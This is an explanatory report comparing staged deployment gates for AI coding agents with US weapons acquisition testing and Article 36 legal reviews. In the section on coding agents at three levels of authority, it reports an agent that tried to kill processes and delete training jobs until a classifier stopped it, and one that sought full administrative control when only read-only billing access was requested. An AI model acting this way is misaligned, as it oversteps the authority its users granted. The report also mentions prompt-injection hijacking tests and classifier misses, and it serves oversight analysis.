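# Staged deployment gates for AI systems as they move toward autonomy

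## What is a deployment gate, and what does it control?

A deployment gate is a decision point at which a system gets more users, access or authority only if its developers have produced the required evidence and someone with the power to refuse has accepted it. Armed forces use a series of these gates to buy weapons. A new missile goes from design to prototype, then to a small production run, then to general service, and an official can hold it back at each step. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a comparable decision because their systems edit files, send messages and run programs as well as answer questions. The companies have to decide how much of this a system may do before a person checks its work.

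### The five parts of a gate

A full description of a deployment gate includes five things: the item up for approval, a claim about that item, the evidence for the claim, the person or body that decides, and the permission that approval grants. The item is specified exactly, down to its version and settings. The permission is whatever the system or its owner may do after approval that was not allowed before.

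Milestone C, a decision in the American procurement system, has all five. The item is a weapon's production design, and the claim is that the design is stable and meets its requirements. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Milestone C* guidance, the evidence typically includes the results of developmental testing, which is done during design by or for the developer. It also typically includes the maturity of the software, the remaining manufacturing risks and any early trial by operational testers, who are independent of the developer and work with typical users. An official called the milestone decision authority decides. Approval lets the programme begin low-rate initial production, a limited run that supplies units for operational testing, and award contracts for that phase.

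Software gates have the same parts, though their owners seldom describe them this way. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user by default before every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes that default as purposefully conservative. Anthropic then built auto mode, in which an automated classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives enough detail to identify every part of the gate.

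| Part | Milestone C | Auto mode, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The production design of a weapon | The coding agent together with its classifier |
| Claim | The design is stable and meets requirements | At least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts |
| Evidence | Developmental test results, any early operational assessment, software maturity, manufacturing risks | Attacks by internal and outside testers, a study with 1,053 paid testers, records of real sessions |
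| Who decides | The milestone decision authority, on the buyer's side | Anthropic, the maker |
| Permission | Low-rate production and the contracts for it | New sessions on three subscription plans run without approval of each action, unless the user has chosen otherwise |

The wording of the claim matters a good deal. In the study behind auto mode, each tester met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts. The testers caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. That easily supports the claim in the table. It also means that 116 dangerous commands got past the classifier, so the same evidence would have sunk a claim that the agent never runs one. (The study may overstate the classifier's advantage, since the testers worked in a mock environment and had no code of their own to lose.)

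The item a gate controls also needs to be specified carefully. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested how often hidden instructions could hijack Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. By the time Anthropic published the figures, OpenAI had already released a new version of the Codex feature under test, so the Codex figures were for the old version.

An agent also needs permission, which good evidence alone does not provide. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. It treats none of these as proof of the others. For example, an agent might pass every test while a contract still forbids it from accessing a client's database. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026)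 states the distinction as "Assurance ≠ Authority". In its design, the operator's software can work out in advance what a changed agent would be allowed to do, but the agent cannot use any of those permissions until the change and the matching authority take effect together.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model given tools and permissions to carry out a task over many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models and takes actions in an environment.

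A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix. The model first outputs a request to open a file. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, checks that the permissions allow this, opens the file and feeds the contents back. The model then outputs an edit, the harness applies it, the model requests a test run, and the process can continue this way for hours. The tools (a terminal, a browser, an email account) determine what the model can reach. The permissions determine which of those tools it may use, on whose files, and whether it needs approval first.

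The harness software determines when people intervene. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harnesses, describes three common arrangements. The agent can stop before each consequential action and wait for approval. It can act and then show the result for inspection before going further. Or it can run freely until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step, makes it stop and call a person. An operator can choose a different arrangement for each task and tool, so the same agent may need approval to send an email but not to read one.

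### Autonomy and capability

Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving each action. People often confuse the two because they assume that a more capable system is also more independent.

Feng and colleagues separate the two with an example in which the model, tools, computer and request stay the same. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code while the user decides what to look into. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the research plan, does the reading and comes back with questions, and the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. Conversely, an agent that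 can only call a calculator has very little reach, yet it may run all day in the background with nobody watching.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a review procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what the agent is able to do. They then choose a permitted level no higher than that grade, based on the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether people can undo them, and who is accountable for them. If the risk is unacceptable even with a person in full control, the application goes back for redesign. Companies already treat their staff this way, since an engineer who is able to do a job may still need approval to start it.

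Most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A high "autonomy" score may therefore mean only that the agent did well on a test of skill.

Usage records show autonomy and capability moving separately, at least for one product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work time in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, where one would expect jumps if capability alone were driving it. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic concedes that length of work is a rough proxy for autonomy, because a better model may finish the same job sooner.

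Users made that shift by changing a setting, and no gate prevented it. A gate controls only the authority that people cannot hand over some other way. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let shell commands through, nearly all of them broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

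### One coding agent at three levels of authority

Take a single coding agent, with the same model throughout, and vary only what it may do.

At the lowest level of autonomy, a coding agent proposes changes and a programmer copies in whatever seems right. The risk is bad advice, such as a plausible fix with a security hole that the programmer fails to notice. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes a ladder of autonomy levels for coding agents, with an evidence requirement for each, and would require no evidence at this level. That may be too lax. *AI-GRACE* warns that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the agent executes nothing. Faulty code can take a service down even if a person installs it, and *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code.

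When the agent makes the changes itself, with a person approving them, its mistakes can be actions rather than just suggestions. It may discard work that the programmer had not yet saved to the project's history, or send a password to an outside server. A single careless approval can allow this, and careless approvals seem to be common. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, so the rate proves little by itself, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan, which suggests that the stream of small approvals wears down their attention.

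The person at the end of the process also sometimes has no independent check to rely on. Khan and K S examined 45 sessions of one developer working with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 57.8% had no such check. The developer was present in these sessions and could still catch faults. The study covers only one developer, and its count leaves out tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent.

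At the highest level of autonomy, the agent merges its changes and releases them to live systems unattended, so a fault can reach customers before anyone has read the code. The agent can also damage the systems it releases to. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lists "the occasional deleted production resource" among the things that get through when users skip permission checks. At Anthropic, a classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand computing units and deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic also reports that when someone asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

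Zheng and colleagues argue that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more often from the goals and limits people set at the start than from mistakes in execution. For example, an agent told to cut storage costs, with no rule about backups, could delete the backups while following its instructions exactly.

Approving an action does not make it easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. A programmer can usually reverse an edit to a shared code repository, but nobody can recall an email from a customer's inbox. Irreversible actions seem rare. Anthropic put them at 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents of many kinds, which is still about 8,000 calls.

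### Staging access, authority and capability

A developer who wants to go slowly can limit who gets the system, what the agent may do, and how capable its model is.

Auto mode is mainly an example of staged access, in which more and more people received much the same authority. It began as a preview for customers on one subscription plan. In August 2026 it became the default for individuals and teams, but large companies still had to switch it on.

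Other schemes expand an agent's authority in stages. *CAGE-1* (2026), a set of readiness levels for business agents, begins with an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no access to live systems. At higher levels, the agent may read and summarise approved information, then prepare actions for a person to approve, then carry out limited actions, and finally run whole approved workflows. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four similar stages, with each promotion depending on demonstrated reliability. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, has not been tested in a trial. The thresholds that Khan and K S set for their upper levels are also proposals, so there is not yet much data on whether an agent that behaves well at one level will behave well at the next.

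Capability is the easiest of the three to overlook. A company may offer a weaker model first and hold back a stronger one. It may also put the stronger model into an existing agent without changing who can use the agent or what it is permitted to do. A model that can find security holes can do far more with the same terminal than one that cannot.

### What defence gates stage

Defence gates mostly stage production and fielding (issuing equipment to units in service). Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon programme may not proceed beyond low-rate initial production until initial operational testing is complete. The rule, in a section Congress added in 1989, limits how many units a manufacturer builds before independent testers have tried the system. It does not strictly prevent use. If the department puts a system into operational use before the final production decision,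 the same section requires the test director's report to reach Congress "as soon as practicable". Some ships and spacecraft have no small initial run, so testers try the first one built, which then goes into service.

A sequence of gates that controls how many missiles a factory makes does not necessarily control what software may do, so anyone who applies it to AI agents has to argue that the two cases are alike. An agent has no production run to limit. Once the model exists, another copy costs little more than the computing time, and one settings change can raise the authority of every copy on the same day. Legal weapons reviews, in which a state determines whether and how it may lawfully use a new weapon, can produce restrictions that are closer to staged authority.

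Which parts of the defence sequence also work for general-purpose agents, which can be used for many tasks their developers did not specify in advance? What could replace any parts that don't?

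## How does defence acquisition separate developmental from operational testing?

American weapon programmes go through developmental testing mainly to find out whether the design works and what needs fixing. They also go through operational testing to find out whether ordinary troops can do their job with the weapon.

A system can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing. For example, a radio might reach its specified range on a test course but be nearly useless to a crew wearing gloves while an enemy jams the signal and forty nearby vehicles use their own radios.

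### A weapon programme from prototype to full production

Suppose the Army wants 2,000 new armoured vehicles and runs the purchase as a major programme.

During technology maturation, contractors and the government's own developmental testers test prototypes and components, such as a new type of armour. Each service also has an operational test agency, which is independent of the programme and reports directly to the head of the service. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), this agency makes an early operational assessment at this stage, which may be based entirely on design reviews, simulations and other people's test data. At Milestone B, the milestone decision authority then decides whether to begin engineering development. Until then, the Army can cancel the programme and lose only what it has already spent.

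At Milestone B, the official who approves development also sets the number of vehicles for low-rate initial production, before the contractor has finished the design.

In engineering development, the contractor turns the prototype into a design that a factory can build. Developmental testers check the design against the specification, and they start shooting at armour panels and other components while there is still time to change them. The operational test agency may lend a few pre-production vehicles to a trained unit and observe how well the unit performs with them. Redesign becomes more expensive as development proceeds, so DOD wants tests to include realistic conditions early. At Milestone C, the milestone decision authority decides whether to start production.

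The factory then builds the low-rate vehicles with parts and processes as close as possible to those intended for full production, because the operational testers need to try what the troops will get. The Army can't undo this spending. If the testers find a serious fault, the Army will have to refit the vehicles, restrict their use or scrap them.

In initial operational testing, the operational test agency gives the vehicles to trained soldiers, who carry out missions in the field under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian Pentagon official, oversees this testing across the services. The Director's staff and the agency analyse the results separately. If the testers lose required data, the test is incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement.

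The milestone decision authority then decides whether to approve full production. If it does, vehicles arrive by the hundred, and units train their crews on them and give up the old ones. The department can still cancel the programme, but it cannot recover the money already spent, and the Army may have no other vehicle to use. Follow-on operational testing continues when the Army modifies the vehicle or gives it a new mission, or when the enemy acquires a new weapon.

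### How the two kinds of testing differ

| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the design meet its specification, and what needs fixing? | Can a unit equipped with the system carry out its missions? |
| Tester | The contractor and government developmental testers | The service's independent operational test agency, overseen by the Director for major programmes |
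| Users | Often engineers and specialist test crews | Trained troops like those who will use it in service |
| Environment | Laboratories and test ranges, where testers control the conditions | The field, with realistic threats, weather and interference |
| Consequence | Design changes, and evidence for Milestone C | A report that Congress must have before the department approves full production |

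In practice, developmental and operational testing overlap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a practice called integrated testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Developmental and operational testers plan some trials together and share the data. This can reveal faults sooner and shorten the final operational test.

Sharing data could let a developer's most flattering results into the independent evaluation. To prevent this, DOD requires the operational test agency to set its criteria for accepting data before anyone collects it. The agency must also review accepted results if later hardware or software changes may have affected them. Initial operational testing must then cover whatever the shared trials left out.

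### Effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality

Operational testers judge a system on up to four qualities, which DOD defines in its test instruction.

Operational effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, including when an enemy tries to interfere. Because the definition refers to the unit, a good machine can still rate poorly. For example, an air-defence gun that hits nearly every drone on a test range is not effective if its crew cannot tell enemy drones from friendly ones quickly enough to protect a convoy.

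Operational suitability is how well people can keep the system in use in the field. It includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, transport and the supply of parts. A truck that can climb any hill but is in the workshop every third day has poor operational suitability.

Survivability is how well the system and its users can withstand a physical attack, such as a mine or missile strike, or a cyberattack, and then resume the mission. A vehicle that hits a mine has good survivability if the crew are unhurt, and better survivability if they can also drive away.

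Lethality is how well a weapon destroys or disables its target. An anti-tank missile that hits the turret every time but leaves the tank able to fire back is accurate without being very lethal. (A transport aircraft carries no weapons, so the testers would leave this one out.)

### What must be finished before full production

Four sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code contain the main requirements. Section 139 establishes the Director's office. The other three cover operational testing, tests with live weapons, and the size of the low-rate production run.

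Section 4171 requires full production to wait for initial operational testing. The U.S. Code also requires the Director to approve the test plan and its funding in writing before testing begins. For a major programme, the Director also decides how many units the testers need. The contractor's employees may take part in the test only in jobs that the department plans for them to do when the weapon is in combat. A company that worked on the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it, unless its only involvement was testing on the government's behalf.

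After the test, the Director writes a report giving an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees. The committees must get the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but cannot edit it. The department may not make its final decision on full production until the committees have the report.

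Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code adds tests with live weapons. A major system designed to protect its users, such as an armoured vehicle, must go through realistic survivability testing before full production. Testers load the vehicle with the fuel and explosives it would normally carry, then fire at it with munitions it is likely to meet in combat. They look mainly at what would happen to the people inside. Missile and major munitions programmes need lethality tests against realistic targets instead. The tests must happen early enough for the developer to correct the design, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress. An upgrade likely to change survivability or lethality significantly requires its own tests.

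The Secretary can waive the live-weapon requirement by certifying to Congress that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The certification must normally come before Milestone B, with a plan for evaluating the system another way. The President can suspend section 4172 in wartime. Section 4171 has no comparable waiver or wartime exception. A reprint of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, last checked in November 2026, shows no changes to section 4171 since 2021.

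Section 4231 limits how much the factory can build in the meantime. GAO wrote in the 1990s that Congress was worried because the department sometimes bought large numbers of weapons before anyone had shown that they worked in operation. The 1989 law therefore defines low-rate production as the smallest quantity needed to supply the testers, set up a production line and allow an orderly increase in output. Ships and military satellites have a looser definition.

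Under section 4231 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the low-rate quantity can exceed 10% of the planned total, but the Secretary must give Congress the reasons. For the Army's 2,000 vehicles, the threshold would be 200. The department could build 400 if it explained why, and it would then own all 400 before seeing the operational test results.

### How far simulation can replace field trials

The U.S. Code requires a major weapon to undergo operational testing in the field before full production. An assessment based "exclusively" on computer modelling, simulation or the study of programme documents does not meet this requirement.

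The law allows extensive simulation alongside the field trial, which is useful because some live tests, such as firing a thousand enemy missiles at a new vehicle, are impractical. DOD allows simulated results to replace some live data if testers have first checked the model against reality, estimated its uncertainty statistically and accredited it for that particular use. A driving simulator accredited for desert conditions, for example, would need further work before it could supply results for deep mud. The Director can waive the accreditation requirement.

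The statute sets no minimum number of trials, so the Director largely decides how much live testing is enough. The Director approves the plan beforehand and afterwards gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate.

### Whether a bad report stops a programme

Section 4171 requires a completed test and a delivered report, but the report does not have to be favourable. Even if the Director reported that a weapon was neither effective nor suitable, the department could lawfully approve full production the next day if it had met its other obligations.

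The U.S. Code attaches no consequence to an unsuccessful operational test. Section 4231 does describe low-rate production as preparation for full production "upon the successful completion of operational testing", but that phrase is part of the definition of low-rate production and seems to express what Congress expected to happen.

The Director has more power before the test than after it. Operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the Director approves the plan in writing, and the programme cannot go to full production without the test, so a Director who thinks a plan is too easy can hold up the whole programme. After the test, the Director can only report the results. The milestone decision authority may decide that a flawed weapon is still better than the one it replaces, and Congress may decide not to pay for it.

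### Why Congress created an independent test office

Congress created the Director's office in 1983. The services already had their own operational testers, but those services also wanted the weapons and reported the results. Members of Congress worried that a weapon's supporters could influence how hard the tests were and what Congress heard about them.

The U.S. Code's Section 139, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, is meant to protect the Director's office from the influence of a weapons program's supporters. The President appoints a civilian as Director with the Senate's consent, and can remove the Director but must give Congress the reasons. The Director may go directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, send observers to any operational test and see any test records in the department. The office is independent of the officials who buy weapons. It may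 advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, so that the Director does not judge the office's own earlier work.

In December 2025 Congress gave the Director a new duty, now listed first, to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. This could weaken the office if officials take it to mean that testers should keep programmes on schedule. The same amendments require the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been cutting the office's staff, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), and ending its public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

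The testers' independence has financial limits too. Funding for operational tests comes from the budget of the weapon under test. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers also depend on programmes to pay for digital tools and other test equipment, which programmes with less money can find hard to do.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an Army air-defence gun with two 40-millimetre cannon and a radar, mounted on an old tank chassis. It was supposed to travel with armoured units and protect them from planes and helicopters. Ford Aerospace was already producing it when the Army ran operational trials, including simulated battles, in 1985.

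John Krings, the first Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, concluded that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces in the simulated combat, although it improved on the older Vulcan gun. He also judged it unsuitable because it was out of action too often. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

Developmental tests could measure whether the radar found a target and whether the shells hit it. The simulated battles showed that the troops around the gun were not adequately protected.

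The Sergeant York is an imperfect example, because earlier tests had already found problems with its radar and reliability, and the Army had continued anyway. Soviet helicopters had also acquired missiles with a longer range than the gun's, so a Sergeant York that fully met its specification might still have failed at its mission. Developmental testing is poorly suited to finding that kind of problem.

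Weinberger, not Krings, had the power to cancel the gun. In October 1986, the year after the cancellation, Congress first required by law that operational testing be completed before going beyond low-rate production. According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code, the rule was originally in the section on live-weapon tests, and Congress moved it to its own section in 1989.

### How faster pathways change the sequence

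GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for the 82 it had examined in 2019. Since 2020, the services have been able to choose among several acquisition pathways, some of which shorten or rearrange the tests.

The middle-tier pathway is for prototypes and equipment that the department wants within two to five years. Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA* reports that Congress made the pathway a permanent part of Title 10 in the 2025 defence policy act. Its main operational test is a demonstration, which may support a decision to start production. The demonstration can be preliminary if the programme will later move to another pathway, but if the equipment will go straight into lasting service, DOD requires testers to plan and run it as if it were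 full initial operational testing. The Director must also approve the test strategy of any programme under the office's oversight before the programme formally enters the pathway, so the planning comes earlier than usual.

The urgent pathway is for equipment that troops need in less than two years, such as a jammer against a new type of roadside bomb. Testers concentrate on what the department must know before it produces and deploys the equipment. Some testing can wait until troops are using it, and the results help the department decide what to do with the equipment in the longer term. Testing usually comes before deployment, but delaying some of it makes sense when troops would otherwise have nothing to counter the threat.

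Software programmes must deliver a first version within a year of getting their money and new capabilities at least once a year after that. A single large test at the end would not work, since there is no end. Operational testers instead watch the developer's automated and manual tests as they happen, including tests of versions that nobody intends to deploy, and look for gaps that later trials should fill. They do this only "as resources allow", however. (DOD has a separate manual for testing systems that use AI.)

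The operational test agency decides whether a software release for operational use gets full initial operational testing or only a lighter operational assessment, based on how critical the new capability is to the mission. The Director must approve the choice for programmes under the office's oversight. DOD states that the lighter assessment cannot replace initial operational testing for programmes on this pathway, so a programme must still undergo full testing even if some of its releases receive only the assessment.

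### GAO's criticism of the test sequence

In the traditional sequence, the most realistic test comes when the design is hardest to change, after production has started and the department has bought some of the weapons.

GAO's December 2025 audit, which was largely about this problem, compared the department's test policies with practices at leading companies: bringing testers in early, testing repeatedly during design, giving testers the developer's digital models, and asking users for feedback throughout. GAO found that the policies for software and urgent programmes included some of these practices, but those for the major and middle-tier pathways, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

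The auditors also examined eight programmes. Officials in nearly half said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for how to develop and buy the weapon. As a result, the contract may not give the government access to the contractor's data and models, and testers may have to negotiate for it years later. Air Force officials said this had sometimes taken an extra year. Navy testers said that most programmes contacted them proactively but that others put it off while they dealt with technical problems, though those may well be the problems testers most want to know about.

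GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve are the same three changes, repeated for the department-wide policies and those of the Air Force, Army and Navy. The thirteenth is for the officials who write acquisition policy.

| Recommended change | Department-wide | Air Force | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers contribute to the acquisition strategy, including access to digital models | Partly accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Partly accepted |
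| Test plans provide for repeated, integrated testing with digital models | Partly accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Partly accepted |
| Test plans include agreements with users on continuing feedback | Partly accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Acquisition policy requires programmes to obtain and use testers' advice | Accepted | – | – | – |

The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Some acceptances may change little. The Air Force agreed to all three of its recommendations but argued that its existing policy already met two of them, and GAO disagreed. The department said it could not require early advice from testers in its test policy until acquisition policy changed, which makes the thirteenth recommendation, on acquisition policy, the most important. The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements because its programmes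 already consult fleet operators when they decide which missions and conditions to test. GAO replied that this was no substitute for a process that collects users' views throughout testing.

The department and the Navy also complained that the draft report unfairly blamed testing for delays. The complaint was fair, and GAO changed the wording. Its auditors think the problems found in testing often began with unrealistic plans, in which officials assumed the weapon would do well and left too little time and money in case it didn't.

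GAO supports its account of the problem better than its recommendations. The audit compared documents with commercial practice but did not measure whether weapon programmes that follow the recommended practices finish sooner or produce better weapons. The policy gap is also narrower than the headline finding suggests. The department's rules for operational testing already call for testers to help with acquisition strategies on every pathway, while its rules for developmental testing do so only for software and middle-tier programmes.

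Early involvement also has a possible drawback, since a tester who has spent five years helping to shape a vehicle may find it harder to report that the vehicle is no good. DOD's existing rules offer some protection, because the operational test agency still has to run its own dedicated tests and the Director's staff analyse the data separately. Those protections would matter more if testers worked with developers from the start.

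In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered changes to the whole acquisition system, including simpler test requirements and less test oversight. GAO had sent its draft to the department five months earlier and did not assess whether the changes would solve the problems it had found.

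## What does a legal weapons review decide, and when must it be repeated?

A legal weapons review decides whether a state can lawfully use a new weapon and under what restrictions. Operational tests can't settle this, because a weapon that works well may still be illegal. For example, a treaty prohibits an artillery shell that injures people mainly with fragments that don't show up on X-rays, even if the shell does everything its buyers wanted in testing.

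### Article 36 of Additional Protocol I

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty rule on weapons reviews. It requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from the time a state starts to study the weapon through its development, purchase and adoption.

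*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) defines the three terms. A weapon is something that can carry out an attack, such as a missile. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the way a force uses either of them, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms. The reviewer considers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. The review covers only the weapon's normal or expected use, because almost any weapon would fail if the reviewer had to rule out every possible misuse. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review even if the seller or another government has already done one.

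More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to review their weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. Many of the others are probably breaking the rule.

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, but both conduct weapons reviews. Two Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discuss the American practice in the *Future of Warfare and Law Series* of the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. The practice is older than the protocol, and DOD directives now require an authorised attorney to review the legality of every new or modified weapon. The American government regards these reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 of the protocol is customary law, which would bind even states that have not joined the protocol.

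A department can rewrite its own policies, so it matters whether the United States has any legal duty to review weapons. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Goussac and Liivoja argue that this duty comes from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has joined. That article commits states to respect the law of war and ensure that others do the same. In their view, a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations.

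Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. In his view, it does not require a review during early study, and the reviewer need consider only the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja see an advantage in Common Article 1 because it also applies after a weapon is fielded, which suits software that may behave differently a year later.

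### The three questions in American reviews

American reviewers ask three questions, which McKee and Colclough take from DOD's *Law of War Manual*.

One question in a legal weapons review is whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering. The traditional example is a lance with a barbed head, which makes the wound worse without stopping the soldier any sooner.

Reviewers also ask whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects to that target. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the example of a cyber tool that attacks everyone who uses a website, whether or not they are combatants. A rifle can also kill a civilian, but it passes this test because a soldier can choose where to point it.

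Finally, reviewers check whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for germ weapons. No treaty currently bans AI weapons as a class, so an AI weapon will usually pass this test unless it fires something already illegal.

A weapon that passes all three may still be lawful only in some circumstances. The attorneys therefore look at how the armed forces plan to use it, identify any restrictions, and may recommend training or rules of engagement to keep its use lawful.

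### Conditions of use and guidance to commanders

Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. No general rule bans incendiary weapons, but using one against people can cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer could approve it for use against unoccupied buildings and vehicles, and forbid its use against personnel.

If the developers cannot show that an AI system is predictable, the reviewer may restrict it to defence, to stable environments, or to use under direct human control at all times. If none of these restrictions would be enough, the reviewer can conclude that the armed forces may not use the system.

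Buchan sees the review as guidance to commanders as well as a decision about the weapon. Three of the most important rules in war depend on the situation at the time of the attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire at military targets, proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precautions require a commander to do everything feasible to reduce that harm. A reviewer cannot settle these questions in advance but can tell the commander which rules the weapon makes harder to follow.

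He imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when driving fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could turn these results into a checklist for commanders, so that they send out the vehicle only in conditions where it can tell combatants from civilians.

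A checklist works only if the commander receives and follows it. A unit under fire may be unwilling to wait for better weather. The reviewer can sometimes avoid relying on the commander by requiring a design change that makes the forbidden use impossible, such as a mechanism that locks the gun above a certain speed.

### Why a lawyer needs error rates

A lawyer cannot judge a weapon's foreseeable effects without knowing how often it makes mistakes and in what conditions, so an overall accuracy figure such as 95% is not enough.

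Suppose recognition software picks out 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for tanks. At a front line with 100 tanks and 10 lorries, it would select about 95 tanks and probably no lorries. On a supply road with 5 tanks and 1,000 lorries, it would select about 5 tanks and 10 lorries, so two-thirds of the vehicles it selected would be civilian. A reviewer might reasonably approve the software for the front line and forbid it on the road, even though its error rates are the same in both places.

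The error rates also depend on the test conditions. If the testers used only clear summer images, the lawyer does not know what the software will do in snow.

International law sets no maximum error rate. The reviewing state has to set its own standard, and experts disagree about whether a machine need only match a trained soldier or must do better. The reviewer can therefore learn the risk from test results, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

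Good results from a large, realistic test are evidence even if nobody can explain how the software achieved them, so Buchan's worry that unexplained results may be "more luck than judgement" seems too pessimistic for such tests. An explanation matters more when the weapon is used somewhere the testers did not try, because without one the lawyer has little basis for expecting the same results.

### Why military AI is harder to review

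Writing in July 2026, Goussac and Liivoja identified four difficulties with military AI: breadth, reliability, information held by industry, and iterative development.

Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons, including intelligence and command, which complicates legal review. A reviewer may need to consider human rights law if forces use the system in police-style operations outside an armed conflict, or the law on self-defence if it informs a decision to start fighting. The same software can also be lawful in one use and unlawful in another, so Goussac and Liivoja want reviewers to state the conditions for lawful use rather than give a yes or no based on the design.

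Reliability is hard to establish because AI systems can be opaque and brittle. They may fail when conditions differ from their training data, and ordinary tests may not reveal that someone has tampered with that data. An enemy can also cause errors without tampering with the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

The companies that build the systems own much of the information about their reliability. The state has to conduct the review, but trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep the test data from the reviewer, who may also lack the expertise to interpret it. In an earlier article in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja note that contracts can also prevent sharing. GAO's auditors found much the same problem with contractors' digital models, and the same remedy probably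 applies, which is for the government to secure the data in the original contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

Iterative development makes it unclear how long an approval lasts. A conventional review happens once, on the assumption that the weapon will not change, but a company may retrain or update an AI system throughout its service.

### Whether decision-support software needs a review

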